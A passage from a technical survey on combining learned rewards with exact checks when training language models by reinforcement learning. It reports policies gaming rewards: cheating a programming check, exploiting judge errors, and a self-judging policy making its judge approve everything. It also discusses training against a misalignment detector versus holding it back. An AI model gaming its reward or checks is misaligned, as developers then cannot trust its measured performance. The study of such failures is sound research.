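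In a group with both passes and failures, the weight $\lambda$ keeps the learned reward's influence small. Take $\lambda = 0.1$ and learned scores with a standard deviation of 0.1. If half the responses pass, the combined reward has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the learned reward typically shifts an advantage by about 0.02. In a group where all responses pass or all fail, the typical shift is 1, fifty times as much. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 85% of groups of sixteen contain only failures, so the learned reward largely determines how the policy changes on that problem, however small its nominal weight. Gwak and Ritter caution that the size of an update also depends on the gradients and on limits on step size, not just on the size of the advantage.

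Even a random score produces updates in unanimous groups, so a gain over training with the check alone doesn't prove that the score was informative. Gwak and Ritter suggest shuffling the scores among the responses, which keeps the advantages the same size but removes their connection to what each response says.

Developers can restore the weight by changing the normalization. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares two variants, Dr. GRPO and DAPO. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so an update from the learned reward stays proportional to $\lambda$. DAPO drops groups in which all rewards are equal. Combined rewards are almost never all equal within a group, so the developer would have to apply the filter to the check results alone.

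Dividing by the standard deviation does the most harm when scores are noisy and close together, because it turns small random differences into large advantages. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument and reports that omitting the division improved both quality and diversity when a reward model supplied the scores. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, saw no benefit from omitting it when they trained a model to call software tools. Their rewards came from rules and contained little noise, which may explain the difference.

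GDPO instead normalizes each reward separately within the group, then adds the results with their weights. In a unanimous group, the check contributes zero and the learned reward keeps its weight, such as 0.1. A final step rescales the whole batch, which partly undoes this. If 85% of the groups are unanimous, a weight of 0.1 effectively becomes about 0.25, and if all of them are, the weight cancels again. *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales rewards by their variance so that each contributes equally, which prevents one reward from dominating the others. This is a poor choice when one reward is a check and another is an error-prone imitation of it, because the imitation would count as much as the check.

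### Additive, gated and within-class rewards

The two signals can also be combined in a gated reward, which includes the learned score only if the response passes the check. Another option is a within-class reward, which uses the learned score to rank passing responses among themselves and failing responses among themselves. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called HERO, which rescales the scores of failing responses to span $-a$ to $a$ and those of passing responses to span $1-b$ to $1+b$. The table shows what each design guarantees under GRPO's normalization.

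| Design | When every pass outranks every fail | All responses fail | All responses pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, $V+\lambda S$ | If $\lambda$ times the range of $S$ is below 1 | Learned reward alone | Learned reward alone |
| Gated, $V(1+\lambda S)$ with $S \ge 0$ | Always | No update | Learned reward alone |
| Within-class | If $a+b<1$ | Learned reward alone | Learned reward alone |

The within-class design keeps passes above fails even if the raw scores have no upper limit, whereas an additive reward can't. But it stretches the scores to the full range even when they are close together. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the scores vary widely. GRPO's normalization cancels any factor shared by all responses to a prompt, just as it cancels $\lambda$, so this weight has an effect only if the developer applies it after normalization.

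Only gating prevents the learned reward from influencing training on groups where every attempt fails. But it also discards any useful signal in those groups, including from right answers that the check rejects because of their form. Verma reports that gating the rewards for desired behaviour behind correctness stopped the policy from raising its reward while getting worse. This worked because the correctness score gave partial credit. When almost every attempt scores zero, the gate withholds those rewards and the policy learns nothing, so Verma recommends starting with demonstrations, partial credit or easier tasks.

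Raising the weight on the check is a weaker remedy. Liu and colleagues found with GDPO that a policy may keep optimizing the easier of two rewards even when the harder one has a larger weight. They found that it worked better to give the easier reward only after the policy succeeded on the harder one.

*H²R* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, reports an accuracy of 45.65% with a strict gate on its process reward, 41.30% with a softer one and 39.13% with none. The share of wrong responses with high process scores was 0%, 18.7% and 34.2%, respectively. The accuracy figures are consistent with 21, 19 and 18 right answers out of 46, and if the test was that small, the differences could easily be due to chance. The process scores are better evidence, because they show a policy receiving high process rewards for solutions that fail.

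The learned reward can also gate the check, to protect against faults in the check. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies the check result by the score of a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the policy's outputs from human demonstrations. On a programming task where the policy could easily learn to cheat the check, multiplying the two worked much better than adding them. When the discriminator recognized a cheating solution, the product gave it no reward, but the sum still rewarded it for passing the check. On a bug-fixing task, the choice made little difference.

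### Training on a proxy or holding it back

A developer can also leave a learned reward out of training and use it only to decide whether to keep the trained model. A 2025 Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues for this use. In its example, 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, one whose goals match its developers' goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers discard every model that fails and try another method, half of the models that pass are aligned, because 9% of all models are aligned and pass, and another 9% are misaligned and pass.

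If developers instead change the training objective to penalize failing the test, the post estimates that probably only 10% of the resulting models are aligned. The earlier figure follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a judgment about training. It assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test has a very similar misaligned counterpart that passes. Training would then turn the model into that counterpart, which takes a much smaller change than making it aligned.

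Only 18% of models pass the test, so developers who hold it back need between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes. The benefit can also be small. The post acknowledges that if only 1% of models are aligned and they pass just twice as often as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter adds that the methods on the list probably succeed or fail together, so trying another one helps less.

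Another commenter objects that training on a proxy may also produce more aligned models. In the post's example, passing the test raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:9 to 1:1. If training on the test made every model pass, the test would no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. Training on it would then beat using it only for selection if training alone raised the share of aligned models above 50%. For a developer who can do only one run and must use the result, any share above 10% is an improvement.

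Selection is also a form of optimization. The post's calculation holds for a fixed passing mark and independent attempts. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt is riskier. In an example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, the output the judge scores highest out of 1,000 is bad 63% of the time. Developers who let validation scores guide their next attempt face a risk somewhere in between. According to the post, they can overfit to those scores, but this is a much smaller problem than training on them.

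When a developer has both a learned reward and a check, the choice between training on the reward and holding it back matters most for faults that the check misses. Giving the reward any positive weight lets training exploit its errors on those faults, and the same reward may be the developer's only cheap way to notice the damage. A developer with two learned rewards can train on one and hold back the other, but this helps only if their errors differ, and rewards learned from the same data may well overrate the same outputs. Even training on the check alone can change how well a held-back reward predicts quality, so the developer still needs some expert labels on the trained policy's outputs.

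## Studies that measure learned scores without training on them

A developer can test a learned score before training on it by scoring responses from existing models and seeing what the scores predict, which costs far less than a training run. Many such studies report only how often the score agrees with a check or with human ratings, which is of limited use to a developer who already has the check. Studies are more useful when they measure what the score adds to a known check result, or whether changes that raise the score also improve outcomes.

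### A judge tested against a hidden outcome

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers gave language-model agents real Python projects, each with an unfixed bug, and asked for a regression test, a small program that should fail while the bug exists and pass once it is fixed. The agents could read the code and run their tests on it but couldn't see the fix. Three agents, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, made 1,255 attempts at 158 tasks.

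The researchers got the visible result by running a submitted test on the faulty code. They then ran the test three more times, using material that neither the agents nor the judges had seen. To meet the hidden endpoint, the test had to pass after the real fix, pass again on a repeat run, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code.

Of the submitted tests, 722 ran and failed on the faulty code, as a regression test should, but only 208 of those (28.8%) met the hidden endpoint. Most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the bug. Rewarding failure on the faulty code in training would therefore have reinforced more than two useless tests for every useful one, which makes this check a poor proxy for the intended goal. A developer who has the fixes could use the hidden endpoint as the check instead, so the question is what a judge can add when nobody has the fixes.

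Judge models read the record of each attempt and graded it from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as how specifically the test targeted the reported bug. The judge's score was the average of these grades. Yan and colleagues predicted the hidden endpoint from the visible result and the tokens, time and number of turns the attempt used, with and without this score. They evaluated the predictions on projects they had not used to fit the prediction model.

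They report accuracy as AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen attempt that met the endpoint above a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for the largest judge, which had 32 billion parameters.

| Information used for the prediction | AUC without the judge | AUC with the judge |
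|---|---|---|
| Visible result | 0.668 | 0.820 |
| Visible result and cost | 0.826 | 0.876 |
| Visible result, cost and counts of the agent's actions | 0.827 | 0.847 |
| Cost, among the 722 tests that failed as wanted | 0.644 | 0.746 |

Given the visible result and the cost, the 32-billion-parameter judge added 0.050 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.095). Four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters, one of which reasoned before grading, added between 0.014 and 0.023, and none of these gains was clearly above zero. They may be real but small, since the study could reliably detect only gains of about 0.024 or more. In paired comparisons, the 32-billion judge beat each of the other four. The pattern was similar in a second model family, where a 27-billion judge added 0.049 and judges of 4 and 12 billion added almost nothing. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so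 the results don't show how much a strong current judge would add.

Cost was about as informative as the judge's score. Adding cost to the visible result raised the AUC to 0.826, while adding the judge's score instead raised it to 0.820. A developer should therefore check what token counts can predict before paying for a judge.

Yan and colleagues also conclude that eight simple measures of behaviour, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran tests, recover most of what the judge adds, but their table gives little support for this. Without the judge, adding the measures raised the AUC only from 0.826 to 0.827, so they didn't supply the judge's information. The judge's contribution fell from 0.050 to 0.020 when the measures were included because the prediction using both did worse than the one without the measures (0.847 against 0.876). The extra variables may have made the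 predictions less reliable on unfamiliar projects.

The judge helped most when the visible result was least informative. Among the 722 tests that failed as wanted, 42.0% of those with above-median scores met the endpoint, compared with 17.2% of the rest. The judge added 0.110 for the weakest agent's attempts, whose visible results predicted the endpoint poorly, but only 0.020 and 0.012 for the two stronger agents. If the same holds within a training run, a judge's contribution would shrink as the policy improves.

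One comparison resembles a GRPO group in which every response gets the same check result. The researchers found 46 pairs of attempts by the same agent at the same task, with the same visible result but different hidden outcomes. The judge gave the successful attempt a higher score in 26 pairs, a lower score in 9 and an equal score in 11. That is better than chance, but when the scores differed, the judge favored the failed attempt about a quarter of the time. Using the score to choose among all of an agent's attempts at a task gained only 0.006. Each agent made only two or four attempts per task, and often there may have been no successful attempt to choose.

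A judge can also look more skilful than it is. When the researchers told the largest judge the visible result, the AUC of its score alone rose from 0.728 to 0.831. But when the prediction also included the visible result and the cost, the informed judge added 0.056, hardly more than the 0.050 it added without being told. Most of its apparent improvement came from repeating the visible result. Showing it the real fix made no clear difference, which is surprising because the fix reveals what a good test should detect.

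The evidence for these estimates is narrow, because two projects supplied 91% of the successful tests. The judges were also general language models following a rubric, and a process reward model trained for the task might do better.

### Whether a higher score means a better outcome

A developer choosing between training changes needs to know whether a change that raises the average score also improves the average outcome, which the trial-level $R^2$ measures. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines this question for companies that want to release changes to an AI product based on a judge's scores, without an A/B test (a randomized experiment on users).

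Schultzberg proves that the Prentice criterion can hold within every trial while effects on the surrogate say nothing about effects on the outcome, and that the reverse can also happen. Let $Z$ be 1 for the new version of the product and 0 for the old one, and let $S$ be the score and $T$ the outcome. For the first part of the proof, suppose that in trial $i$

$$S = \delta_i Z + \zeta, \qquad T = \frac{c_i}{\delta_i}\,S + \nu$$

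where $\zeta$ and $\nu$ are random noise, $\delta_i$ is 1 or 2, and $c_i$ is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The change affects the outcome only through the score, so the Prentice criterion holds. But the effect on the score is $\delta_i$ and the effect on the outcome is $c_i$, which are unrelated. A change that raises the score by 2 points is as likely to harm as to help.

For the second part, we keep the equation for the score and set $T = \delta_i Z + \nu$. The two effects are now equal in every trial, so the score perfectly identifies which changes help. The Prentice criterion still fails because the score measures each case with noise, so among cases with the same score, those from the new version have better outcomes on average.

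The first construction is extreme because it needs a score that is associated with better outcomes in one trial and worse outcomes in the next. The second is closer to ordinary practice, because every learned reward is noisy on single responses. It means that a developer who finds a higher success rate at the same score after training does not have to discard the scorer.

Estimating the trial-level relation from past changes is harder than it looks, because both effects come from finite samples. The squared correlation between the measured effects tends toward

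$$\kappa_S\,\kappa_T\,R^2_{\text{trial}}$$

where each $\kappa$ is the share of the variance in measured effects that reflects real differences between changes. In Schultzberg's example, the real effects on the score have a variance of 4 and measurement noise adds 1, so $\kappa_S$ is 0.8. For the outcome, real effects and noise each have a variance of 0.09, so $\kappa_T$ is 0.5. A true $R^2$ of 0.6 then appears as $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, and a developer might wrongly reject a fairly good score. Subtracting the known noise variances removes most of this error. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and equal parts signal and noise, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average and the corrected one too high by 0.03.

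Even a good score settles few decisions on its own. Suppose the true $R^2$ is 0.6 and the risk that a released change fails to help is limited to 10%. A change in the example must then raise the score by at least 2.94 percentage points to be released without an A/B test, while the average change raises it by 0.5. About 14% of changes meet this threshold, 6% are bad enough to reject outright, and the other 80% still need an A/B test.

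### Errors that differ between old and new outputs

A judge that has the same error rates on old and new outputs only shrinks the measured effect. Suppose a change raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%, and the judge passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. The pass rate rises from 58.55% to 60.25%, so the measured gain is 1.7 points instead of 2.

But if the judge scores the new replies' style slightly lower and passes only 87% of the good ones, their pass rate is 58.3%, so a real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. This example is Schultzberg's, and the opposite error is also easy to construct. If the share of good replies falls to 62% while the judge passes 8% of bad replies in the new style, the pass rate rises by about 0.3 points. More data would make these estimates more precise without correcting the error, and training on the judge's score would favour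 a style like the one in the second example.

Combining different kinds of change can also make a useless score look valuable. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change, one that tends to lower both the score and the outcome and one that tends to raise both. Within each class, a change's effect on the score is unrelated to its effect on the outcome ($R^2$ is zero), but pooling the classes gives an $R^2$ of 0.81. Studies that validate a judge by comparing very different language models are open to this error, since a strong model beats a weak one on almost any measure. They provide little evidence about whether the judge can identify the better of two similar training recipes.

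Schultzberg applied the method to 183 headline changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of randomized tests in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After correction for noise, $R^2$ was 0.023. Under the fitted rule, a headline's rating would have to rise by 134 points to justify using it without a test, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

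The choice of rating probably explains this result. The judge's instructions favoured clarity, and a clear headline may get fewer clicks than one that withholds the point. Noise can't explain the result, because it would have reduced the squared correlation by only about a third. This case illustrates how a precise score can measure the wrong thing, but it doesn't show how well a judge would predict clicks if asked to.

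### Losing the evidence by relying on the score

A company that releases high-scoring changes without testing them collects no evidence about whether those changes improve outcomes. Schultzberg simulated what happens if large gains in the score later stop producing better outcomes. The company had set a limit that at most 10% of its untested releases would fail to help, but the share rose to 31%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs. When the company also tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released untested, it found the problem in 96% of runs, typically within four rounds of releases.

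Developers who use a learned reward to decide which responses to check can lose evidence in the same way. If they check only responses with middling scores, the policy can learn to produce wrong answers with very high scores, and the developers will not catch them. Checking a random share of the high-scoring responses prevents this.

### Which reward models train better policies

A developer may also want to choose among reward models before training. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, looked for measurements that predict which reward model will produce the best policy. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from an 8-billion-parameter model and had each of nine reward models pick preferred and rejected responses. They then trained a copy of the model on each reward model's picks using direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred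 response more likely relative to the rejected one without generating new responses. People cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the trained models' answers.

*Preference Proxy Evaluations* reports a score of 1178 for the original model, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. Five of the nine models trained on reward models scored higher. The best reached 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with the original. The other four scored 2 to 6 points below the original, well within the margin of error, so training on those reward models apparently didn't help. A reward model's size was a poor predictor of the trained model's score. Training on a reward model with 7 billion parameters led to a score of 1204, while training on one with 20 billion from the same family led to 1173, although the larger one was slightly better at recognizing correct answers.

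The best predictor was accuracy on single pairs, or how often the reward model preferred the response people preferred. How well a reward model ranked language models by the average scores it gave their responses had almost no relation to the result. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked language models almost exactly as people did on hard prompts (rank correlation 0.95). But it chose the better response in only 57% of pairs, less often than a naive length baseline (60%), and the policy trained on its choices scored 1173. Errors on single responses can average out in a ranking of models, but they don't when training compares responses to the same prompt.

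A reward model's results in its weakest categories of prompt predicted the trained policy's score better than its average result did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit any weakness. That explanation is plausible but uncertain here, because the study compared only nine reward models. With nine cases, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.96, even before allowing for the many measures the researchers compared.

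*RewardEval* (2026) uses new human prompts, on which reward models score about 20 points lower than on an older benchmark. It reports that its scores correlate highly with results both in choosing among responses and in PPO training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025) tests how well benchmarks predict over-optimization. It recommends comparing many responses from many models, with right and wrong responses that differ as little as possible apart from correctness. But the benchmark designs that tracked over-optimization most closely were worse at predicting some measures of the trained policy's performance, so a single score may not predict both well.

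### Good agreement and poor choices

Judges can agree with a reference overall and still choose badly among responses to one prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied a judge that chose among four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings across all responses, but 0.27 within prompts. Its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

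The difference arises because some prompts get better answers than others from every model. In this dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference ratings. A judge can match the reference on these differences even if it can't identify the best of four answers to a prompt. GRPO training subtracts each group's average score, which removes the differences between prompts, so only the weaker correlation within prompts affects the update.

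The judge also gave two responses equal scores in 67% of comparisons, because it used only about 20 of the available values. Asking it which of two responses was better raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs, some of them very easy. But in two small tests with four responses per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately and used at least twice as many tokens. Pairwise comparison is therefore worth trying, but it doesn't reliably fix the problem.

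The problem was smaller for better judges. On 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and achieved 19%. These figures depend on the reference, a set of stored ratings from an earlier evaluation. Landesberg concedes that such ratings are only a proxy for quality.

A test on mathematics avoids that difficulty. It used 512 problems from Frick and colleagues' data, with 32 responses per problem, each labeled correct or incorrect. The correlation between the judge's scores and correctness was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems, and the judge achieved about 30% of the possible improvement. The gap between the two correlations was smaller with objective labels, but the judge was still weak at identifying which solution was right.

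Easy comparisons can make a judge look more accurate than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt in the main dataset, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but the judge was no better at telling the serious responses apart. A trained policy rarely produces both excellent and absurd answers to the same prompt, so a developer should test a scorer on several responses from the policy itself.

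Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that passing a failed attempt is worse than failing a good one. They used attempts with known outcomes to rewrite a judge's rubric. On customer-service tasks, the share of failed attempts that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, with no significant change in overall agreement. However, both comparisons rest on the same three attempts, so the reduction in false passes could equally be due to chance. Their argument that false passes are the worse error still applies to training, where a false pass reinforces a failure and can spread.

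### Correcting a judge's averages

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used a cheap judge to estimate the average quality of five systems that answered 4,961 prompts. The reference ratings came from GPT-5, which cost 16 times as much, so the study measures agreement with a stronger model, not with people. When they treated the judge's raw scores as quality ratings, their 95% confidence intervals never contained the right value in 50 repetitions. The intervals were narrow because there were thousands of scores, but they were centred on the wrong value.

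Their remedy is to learn from a small labelled sample how scores translate into reference ratings, apply this translation to all responses, and add the average error that remains on the labelled ones. This is close to the control-variate correction, and it restored the coverage to about 95%. It improved comparisons between systems less, since the raw scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly and the best corrected version reached 94%.

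A translation learned on one system may fail on another, so Landesberg and Narayan test whether its average error is zero on each new system, using perhaps 50 to 200 labels. Three systems passed, but the fourth, which was told to be unhelpful, failed because the corrected scores overrated it by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a separate programming experiment, a model that judged its own code also failed the test, with an average error of 0.065.

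The test is weaker than the Prentice criterion, which requires the right success rate at every score, because overrated bad answers and underrated good ones can cancel in the average. Calibration also can't improve a judge's choices between answers to the same prompt, since a mapping that always turns higher scores into higher ratings keeps the answers in the same order. When Landesberg applied such a mapping to five judges, their overall correlation with the reference rose by about 23%, but their choices didn't improve.

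### What fixed outputs leave out

Measurements on existing outputs can underestimate the value of a learned reward. The test by Yan and colleagues shows whether a judge's score contains information that the visible result leaves out. It doesn't measure whether the score reduces noise or identifies the step that made a solution succeed. The researchers say their result is not an argument against process rewards in training.

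The opposite error is more dangerous because overrated answers that are rare before training can dominate afterwards, as in the earlier example of a judge with a rare error. Such answers hardly affect the AUC. If 30% of a policy's answers are right, and a scorer ranks them above all wrong answers except one in every thousand outputs, the AUC is still 0.999.

None of these studies let a policy adapt repeatedly to the score it was earning. Landesberg explicitly excludes repeated optimization, and the headlines in Schultzberg's data came from editors who had never seen the judge's ratings. Frick and colleagues came closest by training on the reward models' choices. But the original model had written all the responses before training began, so no policy could search for new outputs that the reward models would overrate. Frick and colleagues also didn't train a model on check results alone, which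 would have shown whether a learned reward adds anything to a check.

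## Controlled experiments that train with and without a learned reward

Researchers can test whether a learned reward improves training by training copies of one model with and without it and comparing the results. How much this proves depends on what the control group receives, how much computation each group may use, how often the researchers repeat the training, and which outcome they measure. Several studies report gains from a learned reward, but the largest found that rewards for intermediate steps did much worse than the ground-truth check alone after accounting for the computation they required.

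### Ranking responses within the classes set by the check

Tao and colleagues compared HERO with each of its two components, a rule-based check of the final answer and a reward model that ranks passing responses among themselves and failing responses among themselves. They trained three copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems. One copy got its rewards only from the rule-based check, another only from the reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, and the third from HERO. All copies of a model started from the same point, after brief training on that model's own correct solutions.

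The researchers repeated the experiment with problems whose answers the rules handle well, problems whose answers the rules handle badly, and a mixture of both. They then tested the policies on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and on two whose answers a language model had to compare with a reference. Each cell below gives the average accuracy in percent on the first four benchmarks, then on the other two.

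| Model and training problems | Before | Check only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, easily checked | 48.2 / 47.1 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen, hard to check | 48.2 / 47.1 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen, mixed | 48.2 / 47.1 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker, easily checked | 33.3 / 27.0 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 38.1 / 28.7 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
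| OctoThinker, hard to check | 33.3 / 27.0 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 35.4 / 30.9 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
| OctoThinker, mixed | 33.3 / 27.0 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 35.6 / 30.1 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO did best in every row on both kinds of test. On hard-to-check training problems, the learned reward probably helped by correcting the check's errors. Training on these problems with the check alone left Qwen slightly worse on the easily checked tests than before training, while training with the reward model alone improved it by 7 points. In a separate test on 750 responses to hard-to-check problems, the best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of the right ones. It therefore grouped many right answers with the failures, where a reward model could still favour them.

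HERO's gains on easily checked training problems probably came from ranking responses in groups that all failed or all passed. Correcting the check is a less likely explanation. Ranking only the failing responses gave 61.4% accuracy on the easily checked tests, close to the 62.0% of full HERO.

A better check would have brought part of HERO's benefit. When a general language model replaced the rules for judging answers right or wrong, the trained policy scored 62.5% on the hard-to-check tests, a gain over the rules more than half as large as HERO's. The replacement made no difference on the easily checked tests.

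How the two signals were combined also mattered. A weighted sum of the check and the reward model's score reached at best 58.7% on the easily checked tests, compared with 58.3% for the check alone. The reward model's scores were in the tens, so without rescaling they would have outweighed a check result of 0 or 1 even when the check had 90% of the weight. A reward model ten times larger made no clear difference to HERO.

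Training on the reward model alone was unstable. On hard-to-check problems, the reward model's average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 training steps, but accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero at step 150. The paper's main results table lists 79.6% on MATH500 for this method. That figure must come from an earlier checkpoint or another run, so the table shows reward-model-only training at its best.

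The evidence for HERO is weaker than its consistent results suggest. The averages over eight seeds seem to come from repeatedly sampling one trained policy, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. For Qwen, the scores from training on the reward model alone are identical on all four easily checked benchmarks for two different sets of training problems, which is probably a copying error. No arm received shuffled scores, so part of the gain could come from merely having updates in unanimous groups. HERO generates no extra tokens, but a 7-billion-parameter model has to process every response, and the comparison leaves out that computation.

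### Faster at first, worse later

How can a less accurate reward teach faster than a more accurate one? Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point to the reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that the policy is likely to give. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A scorer that gives 0.501 to every right answer and 0.500 to every wrong one is perfectly accurate, but the differences are so small that the policy barely changes. The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

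$$\left(\text{average reward variance at the start}\right)^{-1/3}$$

A variance a thousand times smaller therefore makes this lower bound ten times longer. A check that a policy passes with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but about 0.01 for a problem the policy solves once in a hundred attempts. A learned score can have a much higher variance on such a problem. The theorem applies to the plain policy gradient. GRPO removes some of the effect because it rescales the rewards in each group to the same variance.

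In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on general requests. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth so that the true reward would be easy to measure, and trained five other reward models to imitate it. On pairs of the policy's own responses, these models agreed with ArmoRM only 59% to 66% of the time, but their scores had variances of 0.31 to 0.63, compared with 0.26 for ArmoRM.

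In the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imitation could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training on an imitation, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The model learned much more slowly from a sixth reward, which ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11, than from the imitations. These results come from three runs per reward.

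A wide spread of scores doesn't help if the scores are wrong. When the researchers compared four public reward models, training against the one with the widest spread raised that model's score most, but the true reward rose less because the model was inaccurate. The main experiment used a model that gives graded scores as its ground truth, so it doesn't establish that a learned reward would outpace a right-or-wrong check. A higher learning rate might also have closed part of the early gap.

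Clay and colleagues found a similar pattern with rewards calculated from a known right answer. In their film-quotation experiment, the smaller model reached 10% when they rewarded only the exact sentence, but nearly 50% when they rewarded how closely the spelling matched. But the exact reward worked better for a copy of the model that already knew the quotation fairly well, probably because near misses earned almost the full spelling reward. A finer but imperfect reward can therefore help while success is rare and do harm once the policy succeeds often.

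For the competition problem described earlier, the researchers also used a judge's partial credit to reward a copy of the model that they had first trained to avoid the correct solution. The average reward from the judge rose to about 0.6, but the model never solved the problem.

### A learned reward in place of an exact check

Some tasks can be checked exactly, so researchers can train one model with the exact check and another with a learned reward to measure how much the substitute loses. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cohere, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions that a program can check, such as those about format, length and required words. For the learned reward, DeepSeek-R1 turned each of 56,339 prompts into a checklist, a judge model decided whether a response met each item, and the reward was the share of items met.

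On IFEval, a test of 541 such prompts, the model scored 73.9% before training. Training with the learned reward raised this to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. Training with the exact check raised it to 88.9%, so the learned reward achieved about 70% of the exact check's gain. The researchers tried several learning rates for each reward and reported the best run, and the training prompts used the same kinds of requirement as the test. The gap between the two rewards would probably be larger on a less controlled task.

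Dash and colleagues also traced the source of the lost accuracy. In shorter runs with the larger judge, accuracy was 84.0% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, 86.6% with the true list of requirements, and 87.2% with the exact check. Most of the shortfall therefore came from incomplete or inaccurate checklists rather than from the judge's mistakes about individual items.

The smaller judge did considerably better when it graded each requirement separately. It accepted only 48% of the responses that met every requirement when it gave a single verdict on the whole response. With separate grading, it correctly marked 87% of the met requirements as met, but it also marked 28% of the missed requirements as met.

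The study didn't train a model on both rewards together, so it can't show what the judge would add to the check. On mathematics, which the training didn't cover, the model trained with the learned reward scored slightly higher than the one trained with the exact check, at 90.2% against 87.8% on MATH500. The judge may have rewarded some general quality that the check doesn't measure, but a difference of 12 problems out of 500 is weak evidence for this.

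The researchers also let the policy judge its own responses. The policy's score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Because the same parameters wrote and judged the responses, an update could raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, and the judge drifted toward approving everything. Labelled examples for the judge, several verdicts per item and a penalty for approving items in failed responses prevented the collapse. With these changes, accuracy rose to 77.0% after 100 steps, still far below the result with a separate judge.

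### Judges and learned step rewards beside the check

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) added a judge's score to a check. The score is the average of all possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, if the judge assigns a probability of 60% to a grade of 15 and 40% to a grade of 16, the score is 15.4. Such scores almost never tie, so they can separate responses that would otherwise get the same grade.

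The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, rewarding correct answers, proper format and the judge's rating of the reasoning. Without the judge, the model needed about 1.1 times as many training steps to reach a given accuracy, over three seeds. They also trained a robot policy on one simulated task, where the judge estimated progress from video frames. Without the judge, the policy needed about 1.8 times as many steps, and its final success rate was 69% instead of 76%, over five seeds. The robot's reward adds up estimated levels of progress rather than changes in progress, so it lacks the protection of potential-based rewards.

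Step counts don't include the judge's computation. On mathematics, the 1.1-fold saving in steps disappears if judging adds 10% to the computation per step. The method rates the responses to a prompt by comparing them in pairs. With eight responses, two of which serve as reference points for the others, it needs 21 comparisons, and the judge reads two full responses in each. A language model reads much faster than it writes, but this judging could still easily cancel the saving. In the robot task, judging could add up to 80% to the computation per step before the advantage disappeared. A developer with a physical robot might accept even more, since a faster computer can't shorten the trials.

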